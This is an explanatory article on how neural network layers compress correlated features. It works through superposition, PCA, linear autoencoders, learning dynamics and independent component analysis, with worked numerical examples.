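# How neural networks compress correlated features: distributed codes, superposition and matrix factorisation

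## What it means for a network to compress correlated features

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a text or an image, through a series of layers. Each layer contains units called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number called its activation. The activations of a layer with m neurons form a vector h in an m-dimensional space. Later layers compute their outputs from h, not from the original input.

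Inputs usually have more properties that matter to the network's task than a layer has dimensions. A language model predicts how a text continues, and it does this better if its layers represent whether the text is in French, asks a question, mentions December, and has many other properties. Compression here means fitting the values of d such properties into m dimensions, with m smaller than d, so that later layers can still recover them. A linear map cannot do this for arbitrary values, because any linear map from d dimensions to m sends some different inputs to the same output. But the values that occur in practice are not arbitrary, because many properties occur together, as December and Christmas do, and most are absent from any one text.

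### Features and feature directions

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, either as a yes or no (1 or 0) or as a continuous quantity. The term has no settled definition beyond this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three candidates. Counting every function of the input as a feature seemed too broad to them, since "cat" looks like a feature but "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. Counting only properties that people understand seemed too narrow, since a network that predicts protein structure might use chemistry nobody has described yet. They loosely settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) took the broad option in *How Many Features Can a Language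 Model Store Under the Linear Representation*, defining a feature as any function from texts to numbers, whether or not a network represents it. The mathematics below works under any of these definitions because it takes the list of features as given. The choice of definition matters more when someone has to find the features of a trained network.

The usual model of how a layer holds features is a weighted sum:

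h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d = Wf

Here f_i is the value of feature i, and w_i is the feature direction, a vector with m entries along which the layer represents that value. The matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, is the encoder. For example, the vector for "in French" is included in the sum only if the text is in French. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work approximately like this. It concerns only the last step, from a feature's value to the activations, so the value itself may be hard to compute. Deciding whether a text is sarcastic, for instance, may take many layers of nonlinear computation.

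Elhage and colleagues gave a practical reason to expect this format. Most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly written feature in a single step. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors by which language models represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one set of embeddings, GloVe, reached 75% accuracy on an early test of such analogies and fell below 30% on a larger one. They also note that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which contradicts the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear.

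Whether a network appears to represent information linearly can also depend on which feature is tested. Lee and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear readouts on a network that had learned from records of Othello games. The readouts distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy, but black from white with only 62 to 75%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. It seems right to read the hypothesis that way, as a good approximation for many features and a poor one for some.

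### One neuron per feature, sparse codes and distributed codes

The weighted sum does not specify how feature directions relate to individual neurons. The table gives three possible encoders for four features of a text in a layer with four neurons. Each bracket lists the four neurons' activations when one feature has value 1 and the others are absent.

| Code | In French | A question | About football | Mentions a date | Active neurons |
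|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Sparse | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0, −0.71, 0.71) | 2 |
| Distributed | (½, ½, ½, ½) | (½, −½, ½, −½) | (½, ½, −½, −½) | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 4 |

With one neuron per feature, an observer can read each feature's value from its neuron. A sparse code has few nonzero entries on any one input. Two of the four entries are nonzero in this example, which is not few, but in a layer of several thousand neurons, the same kind of code might have only a few dozen active. A distributed code represents each feature with many neurons and uses each neuron for many features. The first neuron of the distributed code outputs half the sum of all four feature values, so its output rises for French texts, questions, football and dates. A neuron that responds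 to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without being short of space. The layer in this example has exactly as much space as it needs. The four directions are perpendicular to one another in every row of the table, and each row is a rotation of the others. Multiplying each of the four activations in the distributed code by ½ and adding the results recovers the value of "in French" exactly, because the contributions of the other three features cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* with two features and a 45° rotation, which the sparse row applies to each pair. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) calls a rotated code of this kind distributed only in a trivial sense.

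Whether features should line up with neurons depends on the layer. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives training some reason to align features with neurons. Elhage and colleagues say that such layers have a privileged basis. Word embeddings don't have one, because one could rotate them and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the model's outputs. Whether a layer compresses its features must therefore depend on the angles between the feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change.

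### Why correlation allows compression

None of the encoders in the table compresses anything, since each uses four dimensions for four features. Saving a dimension requires some regularity in the feature values, and correlation is the most familiar kind. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means:

Cov(f_i, f_j) = E[(f_i − E f_i)(f_j − E f_j)]

The covariance of two features is positive when they tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when they have no linear relation. The covariance of a feature with itself is its variance, and correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The covariances of all pairs of d features form a d × d matrix, Σ.

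*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the words "December" and "Christmas" as an example of correlated features in text. Suppose the two features have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), and both are shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A layer with a single dimension could store their sum, and a later layer could estimate either value by halving it. The error for "December" is then half the difference between the two features, and its variance is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/4 = 0.1, so the single stored number keeps 90% of the variance of each feature. If the features were uncorrelated, the error variance would be 0.5, and the layer would keep only half of each feature's variance.

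Compressing two correlated features into one dimension discards the difference between them, so it cannot accurately represent text about Christmas shopping in October. Representing both features exactly still takes two dimensions, but the second accounts for little of the variation. Compression saves more dimensions when there are many correlated features. If their covariance matrix Σ has rank r, all the variation in the d feature values lies in an r-dimensional subspace, and a layer of width r can hold it without loss. Real covariance matrices rarely have exactly low rank, but a few directions often account for most of the variance. Principal component analysis is the standard method for finding them.

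The view of neural representation as compression goes back to the physiologist Horace Barlow, who built on Claude Shannon's information theory. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that sensory relays, where nerve fibres pass signals on, recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused, 1 − H/(CT), where H is the average information in a message, T its duration and C the capacity of the channel. In his smallest example, two input fibres A and B both fire rarely, and B almost never fires without A. The code that uses the fewest impulses leaves both output fibres silent in the most common case, when neither input fires, and fires both in the rarest, when B fires without A. One output must then fire exactly when A and B differ, so it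 represents a relation between the inputs and can't be described by its response to either one alone. Barlow was minimising impulses, and he allowed the number of fibres to grow. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) withdrew part of the proposal. About two million optic nerve fibres feed roughly a billion neurons in the primary visual cortex, so the brain does not seem to minimise the number of neurons, and he now thought that redundancy matters mainly as a source of knowledge about the environment. His correction applies less to an artificial layer, because the designer fixes its width in advance.

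### Sparsity as a second resource

In Barlow's example, fibres A and B are linked, and both are also usually silent. A feature is sparse if it is rarely nonzero, and its activation density is the probability that it is nonzero. Sparsity and correlation can occur separately. Temperatures at a hundred neighbouring weather stations are never sparse, but they are so strongly correlated that a few directions describe them well. The subjects of encyclopaedia articles are nearly the opposite. They are sparse, because each article concerns very few of them, but subjects such as beekeeping, bankruptcy law and the bassoon have almost no correlation with one another, so no small set of directions captures most of their variance.

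A counting argument adapted from Olah shows why this helps. Twenty neurons that are each on or off have about a million joint states, and twenty yes-or-no features that combine freely use all of them. A hundred features of which at most three are present at once produce only 166,751 combinations, so twenty neurons can represent them all. The saving comes entirely from combinations that never occur, and it would vanish if the features became common. *Toy Models of Superposition* supported this argument with trained networks. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) goes further and makes sparsity part of the linear representation hypothesis, with a fixed upper limit on the number of features that any input may use.

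Text offers both resources at once. Words such as "December" and "Christmas" are correlated, and each is also missing from most passages.

### Decoders, recovery and superposition

Fitting the values into a layer is useful only if something can get them out again. A decoder is a function that takes the hidden vector h and returns an estimate f̂_i of each feature. A linear decoder multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds them up, perhaps with a constant. A nonlinear decoder may do more, such as setting every negative result to zero, an operation known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU. The usual score for feature i is the explained variance:

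R_i² = 1 − E[(f_i − f̂_i)²] / Var(f_i)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average. In the December example, both features score 0.9.

Linear decoders can exploit correlation but not sparsity, because the error of the best linear decoder depends only on the encoder and Σ, and Σ does not determine how often a feature is exactly zero. If the features are uncorrelated, their scores under a linear decoder sum to at most m, however sparse they are. Two uncorrelated features in one dimension can therefore have an average score of at most 0.5.

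A ReLU removes this ceiling, as Shi and colleagues show with a small example. Two independent yes-or-no features, each present with probability p, share one neuron, and the encoder writes them in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder treats a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It errs only when both features are present, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is present. Each feature scores 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder scores 0.5 for every p. A low score from a linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent from a layer.

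Prieto and colleagues define superposition in a way that covers both examples. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other (their inner product is not zero) and a decoder exists that recovers every feature in the set to a stated accuracy, R_i² ≥ 1 − ε. If a linear decoder suffices for a feature, they call the superposition linear, as with December and Christmas at ε = 0.1. If only a nonlinear decoder reaches the required accuracy, they call it nonlinear, as with the two rare features on one neuron. Elhage and colleagues had used the word for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. The newer definition excludes rotated codes, whose directions do not overlap, and features that overlap so much that no decoder can recover them to the required accuracy. It includes some cases without compression, since two features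 in two dimensions can also have overlapping directions.

In that last case the overlap does no harm. A linear decoder reads feature i with a vector v_i of its own, and its output is

v_i·h = (v_i·w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i·w_j) f_j

where the Σ here is an ordinary sum. The second term is interference, the contribution of other active features to the readout of this one. Garg and colleagues illustrate it with the features "cat" and "happy", whose directions form an acute angle in a plane. Reading "cat" along a vector perpendicular to the "happy" direction, and "happy" along a vector perpendicular to the "cat" direction, recovers both exactly.

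When features outnumber dimensions, no choice of readout vectors can remove all interference for every possible input. Garg and colleagues proved that to keep interference small for every combination of k active features, a linear decoder needs a width that grows almost with the square of k, whereas a suitable nonlinear decoder needs a width roughly proportional to k. Much of the linear decoder's extra width comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, found that a width roughly proportional to k is also enough for a linear decoder if it only has to succeed with high probability on a given input.

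## Linear compression: principal component analysis and linear autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses correlated features using only linear operations. It finds the m perpendicular directions in the space of feature values that account for the most variance, and keeps only the coordinates along them. No linear encoder and decoder of width m can reconstruct the features with a smaller average squared error. A simple kind of neural network reaches the same solution through training. The mathematics of this network is almost fully understood, so we can work out exactly what training determines about its hidden layer and what it leaves open.

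### Minimising the reconstruction error

Suppose that each of the d features has mean 0 (subtracting the averages ensures this) and that their covariance matrix is Σ. A linear decoder that receives only m numbers can produce only reconstructions that lie in some m-dimensional subspace. The point of that subspace closest to f is its orthogonal projection Pf, where the d × d matrix P is the projector onto the subspace. The error f − Pf is perpendicular to Pf, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

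E‖f − Pf‖² = E‖f‖² − E‖Pf‖² = tr(Σ) − tr(PΣ)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the features. Minimising the error therefore means choosing the subspace that keeps the most variance.

In one dimension, the subspace is a line along a unit vector u, and it keeps the variance uᵀΣu. Maximising this variance while holding the length of u at 1 gives Σu = λu. The solutions are the eigenvectors of Σ, which are the directions that Σ scales without turning. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector, so the best line follows the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

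For larger m, we order the eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d so that their eigenvalues satisfy λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. A projector P onto m dimensions includes a share p_k = u_kᵀPu_k of each eigenvector u_k. Each share lies between 0 and 1, the shares add up to m, and the variance kept is p₁λ₁ + … + p_dλ_d. This sum is largest when the first m shares equal 1 and the rest equal 0. The best subspace is therefore the span of the first m eigenvectors, called the principal subspace. The eigenvectors are called the principal directions, and the remaining error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

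If the features "December" and "Christmas" each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their covariance matrix has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, the direction of their sum, with eigenvalue 1.8, and (1, −1)/√2, the direction of their difference, with eigenvalue 0.2. The sum, which the previous section used, is the best single number to store because it keeps 90% of the total variance. For any positive correlation ρ, the eigenvalues are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, so the share of variance that one dimension keeps falls from 100% when ρ is 1 towards 50% as ρ approaches 0.

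A more general form of the result comes from psychology. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, approximated a table of test scores, with one row per test and one column per person, by a simpler table of rank r. They used the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of terms s_k u_k v_kᵀ, where the u_k are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the v_k, and the singular values s_k are never negative. The closest table of rank r keeps the r terms with the largest singular values, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. This table is unique unless the last singular value kept equals the first one discarded. If the table contains feature values instead of scores, with one column per text, the u_k are the principal directions, and each s_k², divided by the number of texts, is an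 eigenvalue of Σ.

### Linear autoencoders learn the principal subspace

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. In a linear autoencoder, the encoder computes h = Wf and the decoder, a d × m matrix D, computes f̂ = DWf. The product DW has rank at most m, so the error can't be lower than PCA's, and the network reaches this minimum when DW = P.

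The error is not a convex function of W and D together, so training could get stuck in a poor local minimum if there were one, but Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that there are none. Every other point where the gradient is zero, such as one where DW projects onto a different set of m eigenvectors, is a saddle point, from which some small change to the weights lowers the error. For example, with one hidden unit and the two features above, a network that stores the difference between "December" and "Christmas" has a gradient of zero and an error of 1.8, but turning its direction slightly towards the sum lowers the error. Baldi and Hornik acknowledged that gradient descent could in theory stall at a saddle point, but thought this unlikely given earlier simulations. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended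 the result to linear networks of any depth. Deeper networks have some saddle points with no direction of downward curvature, which may be harder to leave.

Elhage et al. and Prieto et al. studied superposition in autoencoders with tied weights, meaning that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, D = Wᵀ. In the linear version, the reconstruction is WᵀWf, and at the optimum WᵀW = P. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the inner product w_i·w_j, so the covariance matrix determines the length of every feature direction and the angle between every pair, unless the eigenvalues on either side of the cut-off are equal. Prieto et al. point out that the squared lengths add up to m, the trace of P, however many features there are.

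In the December example, both feature directions are the single number 0.71, and every entry of P is ½. Reconstructing "December" from half its own value alone would leave an error variance of 0.25, and the interference from "Christmas" lowers it to 0.1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, and for this reason they regard PCA as a form of superposition. If Σ has rank at most m, the interference equals (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i, which is exactly what the feature's own contribution leaves out.

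### Why individual hidden units have no fixed meaning

Even when training determines the product DW, it does not determine W. For any invertible m × m matrix G, replacing W with GW and D with DG⁻¹ leaves DW unchanged, so every reconstruction and the loss stay the same.

Suppose a layer of width 2 has to store z₁, the sum of "December" and "Christmas", and z₂, the sum of "football" and "goalkeeper". One trained network might have a hidden unit for each sum. Another might have units that output z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, and a third might have units that output z₁ + 5z₂ and z₂. All three reconstruct the features equally well. The unit that outputs z₁ + z₂ is polysemantic only because of an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

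Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end with a rather random-looking G. They thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA, and why their hidden units seemed to contribute equally.

The ambiguity is larger than the rotation of neurons in the previous section, because G can stretch the hidden space as well as rotate it. So in a linear autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder weights, even the angles between feature directions are arbitrary. Tied weights rule out stretching and leave only rotations and reflections, because WᵀW must equal P. The angle between two feature directions is therefore informative only if something in the network or its training fixes the scale of the hidden coordinates.

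### What a penalty on the weights changes

L2 regularisation, a common addition to training, can fix this scale. It adds γ(‖W‖² + ‖D‖²) to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights in W and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, discovered the penalty's effect through a puzzling earlier result. Plaut (2018) had reported recovering the individual principal directions from a trained linear autoencoder, which the ambiguity should have made impossible, but the code turned out to use an L2 penalty.

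The penalty discourages choices of G that make one matrix much larger than the other. Doubling every weight in W and halving every weight in D leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but if the two matrices had contributed equally to the penalty, their total more than doubles (from 1 + 1 to 4 + ¼). The penalty is smallest when the encoder and decoder are transposes of each other, which leaves only rotations and reflections as choices of G. Kunin and colleagues proved that the two matrices are transposes wherever the gradient is zero, not only at the minimum.

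The penalty also shrinks the reconstruction. It multiplies the component along a principal direction with variance λ_k by 1 − γ/λ_k, or by zero if λ_k is smaller than γ. Suppose γ is 0.3 and the December example has two hidden units, which would be enough to store both features exactly without the penalty. The sum then keeps 83% of its size, but the difference, which has a variance of only 0.2, disappears.

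This uneven shrinkage makes the principal directions recoverable. The decoder's singular values are now √(1 − γ/λ_k), which differ between directions, so an SVD of the decoder returns the principal directions however the hidden units are rotated. Tied weights without a penalty are not enough, because all the singular values are then 1 and the SVD can return any set of perpendicular directions in the subspace. Kunin and colleagues trained autoencoders with nine hidden units on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using separate penalties on W and D, a penalty on the product DW, or no penalty. Only the separate penalties produced a decoder whose singular vectors matched the principal directions.

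The hidden units still mix the principal components, because a rotation does not increase a uniform penalty. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) removed this freedom to rotate by giving each hidden unit a penalty of a different strength. At the minimum, the unit with the weakest penalty represents the direction with the most variance, the next unit represents the next direction, and so on, with only the signs of the directions left arbitrary.

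Gradient descent reaches this solution slowly. Rotating the hidden coordinates doesn't change the reconstruction error and changes the penalty only a little, so the loss surface resembles a curved valley with steep walls and a nearly level floor. The network soon finds the principal subspace, which corresponds to reaching the floor. It then has to move along the floor to the right rotation, with steps small enough not to climb the walls. The condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, measures how severe the problem is. Bao and colleagues showed that for width m it is at least

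2(m − 1)(λ₁ − λ_m)[(λ₂ − λ_m) + … + (λ_{m−1} − λ_m)] / (λ₁λ_m)

even with the best possible choice of penalties. If the eigenvalues are 10, 9, …, 1 and the width is 10, the bound is 583. If they are 20, 19, …, 1 and the width is 20, it is 6,173, so doubling the width makes the bound about ten times larger.

In tests on synthetic data with 1,000 input dimensions, the wider autoencoders with unequal penalties did not come close to aligning their hidden units with the principal components within 50,000 passes through the data. An alternative method, which trains the first few hidden units to reconstruct the input without the rest, also scaled poorly. Alignment became much faster when Bao and colleagues added a rotation of the hidden coordinates to each training step, so the slowness comes from how gradient descent handles these losses, not from the problem itself. Reconstruction error falls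 quickly even when alignment is slow, so a good loss curve is almost no evidence that individual hidden units correspond to principal components.

### Strong correlations are learned first

The subspace that a network ends up with also depends on when training stops. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations of gradient descent for a linear network with one hidden layer that maps inputs x to outputs y, which need not equal the inputs. The SVD of the input-output correlation matrix E[yxᵀ] splits the training data into modes, each of which links a pattern across inputs to a pattern across outputs with a strength s. To obtain an exact solution, they assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and initial weights that keep the modes from interacting. Each mode then has a weight a into the hidden layer and a weight b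 out of it, which change according to

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Each weight changes in proportion to the other, so learning hardly moves while both are near zero. If a = b, the product q = ab obeys τ dq/dt = 2q(s − q). It grows exponentially at first and then levels off at s, which gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from a small value ε, it comes within ε of s after a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so a mode that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long. In a network without a hidden layer, all modes take about the same time, whatever their strength.

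A hidden layer of width m learns the m strongest modes, which give Eckart and Young's best rank-m approximation to the input-output correlations. For a linear autoencoder, the same calculation gives mode k a learning time proportional to 1/λ_k. With two hidden units, the network therefore learns the sum of "December" and "Christmas" in a ninth of the time it takes to learn their difference. Stopping training early has much the same effect as using a narrower layer.

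*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the result to hierarchical categories. The smallest network in the paper learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The table uses a variant of this example whose singular values are easy to compute. All four items grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The learning times ignore the logarithm. The last column gives the network's prediction for "salmon can fly" after it has learned each successive mode.

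| Mode | Singular value | Relative learning time | Prediction for "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 2.65 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The network separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon. Between these two stages, it treats the two animals alike and gives the salmon half of the canary's correct value for flying. This error grows and then vanishes while the training data stay the same. Saxe and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their own version and compared it to temporary false beliefs in children, such as that worms have bones. They proved that this pattern never occurs in a network without a hidden layer.

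The same order also appears in data from a model of evolution, in which properties pass down a branching tree and occasionally mutate. Broad distinctions in these data have larger singular values than fine ones, so the network learns them earlier. Breadth matters only through the singular values, so if categories at an intermediate level differ strongly enough from one another, the network learns those first.

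A group of correlated properties can also be too weak to learn at all. For a category of K_o items that tend to share K_f properties, in a noisy dataset of N_o items and N_f properties, Saxe and colleagues derived the condition

SNR × K_oK_f / √(N_oN_f) > 1

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties passes the threshold, and one of 30 items and 30 properties does not.

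These results are for linear networks. In the 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network on 32 items from a five-level tree, and its learning curves stayed reasonably close to the formula. They warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem, so for nonlinear networks in general it seems safer to treat "strongest correlations first" as a tendency than as a law.

### What PCA cannot recover

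PCA is the best linear method for compressing features, but not necessarily a good method for identifying them. Principal directions are perpendicular by definition, while the directions a network uses to represent features can meet at any angle. Even when PCA is applied directly to the values of "December" and "Christmas", it returns their sum and difference rather than the original features.

An m-dimensional layer also has at most m principal directions, however many features it stores. In the earlier example of a neuron that holds two rare features as h = f₁ − f₂, PCA finds a single component.

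PCA ranks components by variance, which depends on the units and frequency of the features as well as on the relations between them. If the values of "December" were ten times larger, the first principal direction would point almost entirely along "December", and one dimension would keep 64% of the variance of "Christmas" instead of 90%. A yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.0099 if it is present in 1% of texts and 0.25 if it is present in half of them. If two such features are uncorrelated, PCA ranks the rare one below the common one even if the network's task depends equally on both.

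Eckart and Young asked whether the components of a table of test scores could stand for separate mental abilities. They suggested that this interpretation would be appropriate if two groups of people who took the same tests produced the same component directions. But any two groups with the same covariance matrix would pass this check, whether or not the directions corresponded to separate abilities.

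If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, all the eigenvalues are equal, and every set of perpendicular directions is as good as any other. The features then can't be identified from covariance alone, so a method that separates them, such as independent component analysis, has to use other statistics of the data.

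## Independent components, non-negative parts and sparse codes

Independent component analysis (ICA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse coding try to find the features that PCA mixes together. Like PCA, they approximate a table of data by the product of two other tables:

X ≈ ZD

The table X has one row for each data point, such as a text, and one column for each measurement, such as a neuron's activation. Each of the K rows of the dictionary D is a direction in the space of measurements. The coefficients in Z give the amount of each direction in each data point. If the data are the hidden vectors h = Wf of a layer, then ideally the rows of D are the feature directions and the columns of Z are the feature values.

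The data alone don't determine the factorisation, since (ZG)(G⁻¹D) = ZD for any invertible matrix G. The linear autoencoder has the same ambiguity. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, explain that constraints on Z and D rule out most choices of G. They usually can't rule out reordering the directions, or stretching one while shrinking its coefficients, but these changes rarely matter. The methods differ in the constraints they use.

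| Method | Constraint | Number of directions | Is the result unique? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular directions, uncorrelated coefficients | At most the number of dimensions | Yes, if no two eigenvalues are equal | Returns mixtures, such as the sum and difference of two features |
| ICA | Coefficients as independent as possible | At most the number of dimensions | Yes, if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian | Cannot return two correlated features |
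| NMF | No negative entries in Z or D | Usually fewer than the number of dimensions | Yes, if both Z and D are "sufficiently scattered" (defined below) | Several different dictionaries fit equally well |
| Sparse coding | A penalty on nonzero coefficients | Can exceed the number of dimensions | No general guarantee for the dictionary | Gives a direction to a frequent combination of features |

### Independent component analysis

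*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces ICA with the example of two people speaking at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. ICA assumes that the voices, called sources, are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. Independence is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

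The standard procedure has three steps. Centring subtracts the mean of each measurement. Whitening expresses each data point in coordinates along the principal directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that the data have variance 1 in every direction. The last step rotates the whitened data. A rotation is enough because the sources can also be scaled to have variance 1, and only a rotation or reflection can turn uncorrelated variables of variance 1 into others of the same kind. With n sources, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, so with two sources the only unknown is the angle of rotation.

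Covariances cannot determine this angle, because whitened data have the same covariance matrix after any rotation. ICA instead uses the shape of the distribution, and looks for the rotation that makes its outputs as far from Gaussian (the bell curve) as possible. It does this because, by the central limit theorem, a mixture of independent sources is usually closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves.

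One measure of the difference from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean 0, it is

E[y⁴] / (E[y²])² − 3

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian and negative for flat distributions. It is positive for sparse features because they are usually zero and occasionally far from it.

Suppose there are two independent sources, each of which is +1 with probability 0.05, −1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. Both E[s²] and E[s⁴] are 0.1, so each source has an excess kurtosis of 0.1/0.01 − 3 = 7. Now take the mixture halfway between them, (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Its variance is again 0.1, but its fourth moment is only 0.065, which gives an excess kurtosis of 3.5. An output at an angle θ from the first source has

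excess kurtosis = 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The variance is 0.1 at every angle, so PCA cannot single out a direction, but the kurtosis is highest exactly at the two sources, so ICA can find them.

The two mixtures (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 also show that uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. If the first is at its maximum of 1.41, both sources must be +1, so the second must be 0.

Hyvärinen and Oja recommend an algorithm called FastICA, which finds one source at a time by repeating an update. With kurtosis as the measure, the update replaces a unit vector w with E[x(w·x)³] − 3w, where x is a whitened data point, and rescales the result to length 1. In the example, each update cubes the tangent of the angle between w and the nearer source. If w starts 30° away, it is 10.9° away after one update, 0.4° after two and less than 0.0001° after three. FastICA then searches for further sources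 only in directions perpendicular to those it has already found.

Estimates of kurtosis depend heavily on extreme values. If a sample contains 999 values from a Gaussian and one value ten standard deviations from the mean, the estimated excess kurtosis is nearly 8, higher than that of the sparse sources above. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore prefer measures based on functions that grow more slowly than the fourth power, such as the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine.

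ICA cannot separate two Gaussian sources. The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, so it is the same in every direction. Any rotation of the sources gives two outputs that are just as independent, so no statistic can identify the originals. ICA can still recover a single Gaussian source, because only one perpendicular direction remains once it has found all the others.

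### What happens when sources are not independent

ICA returns directions even when its independence assumption fails. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, among uncorrelated outputs of variance 1, the most non-Gaussian set also has the least mutual information, a measure of all statistical dependence between the outputs. If no rotation makes the outputs independent, ICA still finds the least dependent set, but they need not match anything that generated the data.

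Independence is most plausible when the sources are physically separate. Hyvärinen and Oja describe an experiment in which 122 sensors recorded the magnetic field around a volunteer's head while he blinked, moved his eyes and clenched his teeth. The experimenters also placed a digital watch a metre away. ICA assigned the blinks, the heartbeat, the jaw muscles and the watch to separate components.

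*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies the same procedure to the activations of language models, but features of text are often far from independent. Whitening forces the outputs of ICA to be uncorrelated, so ICA cannot return both "December" and "Christmas" if they have a correlation of 0.8. At best, treating the two features equally, it could return two outputs that each have a correlation of 0.89 with one feature and 0.45 with the other. Like PCA, standard ICA returns no more directions than the data have dimensions.

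### Independent components of natural images

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, tested ICA on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four images of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They compared it with PCA and a symmetric form of whitening. Each method learned 144 filters, each a set of weights that turns the pixels of a patch into one output. Their ICA algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped function and maximises the joint entropy of the results. The symmetric whitening keeps each output close to one pixel of the original patch.

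| Method | Typical filter | Mean excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Waves across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| Symmetric whitening | One pixel compared with its surroundings | 4.5 |
| ICA | An edge at a particular place and angle | 10.04 |

All three methods produce uncorrelated outputs, so the differences between their filters come from other properties of the data. Bell and Sejnowski explain the edges by noting that an edge in an image is a sum of many waves of different frequencies whose phases line up at one place. The covariances of the pixels depend on the strength of the waves but not on their phases, so an algorithm that uses only covariances cannot detect this alignment, while ICA can.

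The ICA filters resemble the response patterns of simple cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Bell and Sejnowski took this as support for Barlow's idea that the brain reduces redundancy. The filters' outputs were not fully independent, but the joint distribution of two ICA outputs was closer to the product of their separate distributions than with the other methods. The result also depends somewhat on how the images are prepared. When Bell and Sejnowski ran the same algorithm on differently filtered images, the learned dictionary covered a wider range of scales and its directions were more localised.

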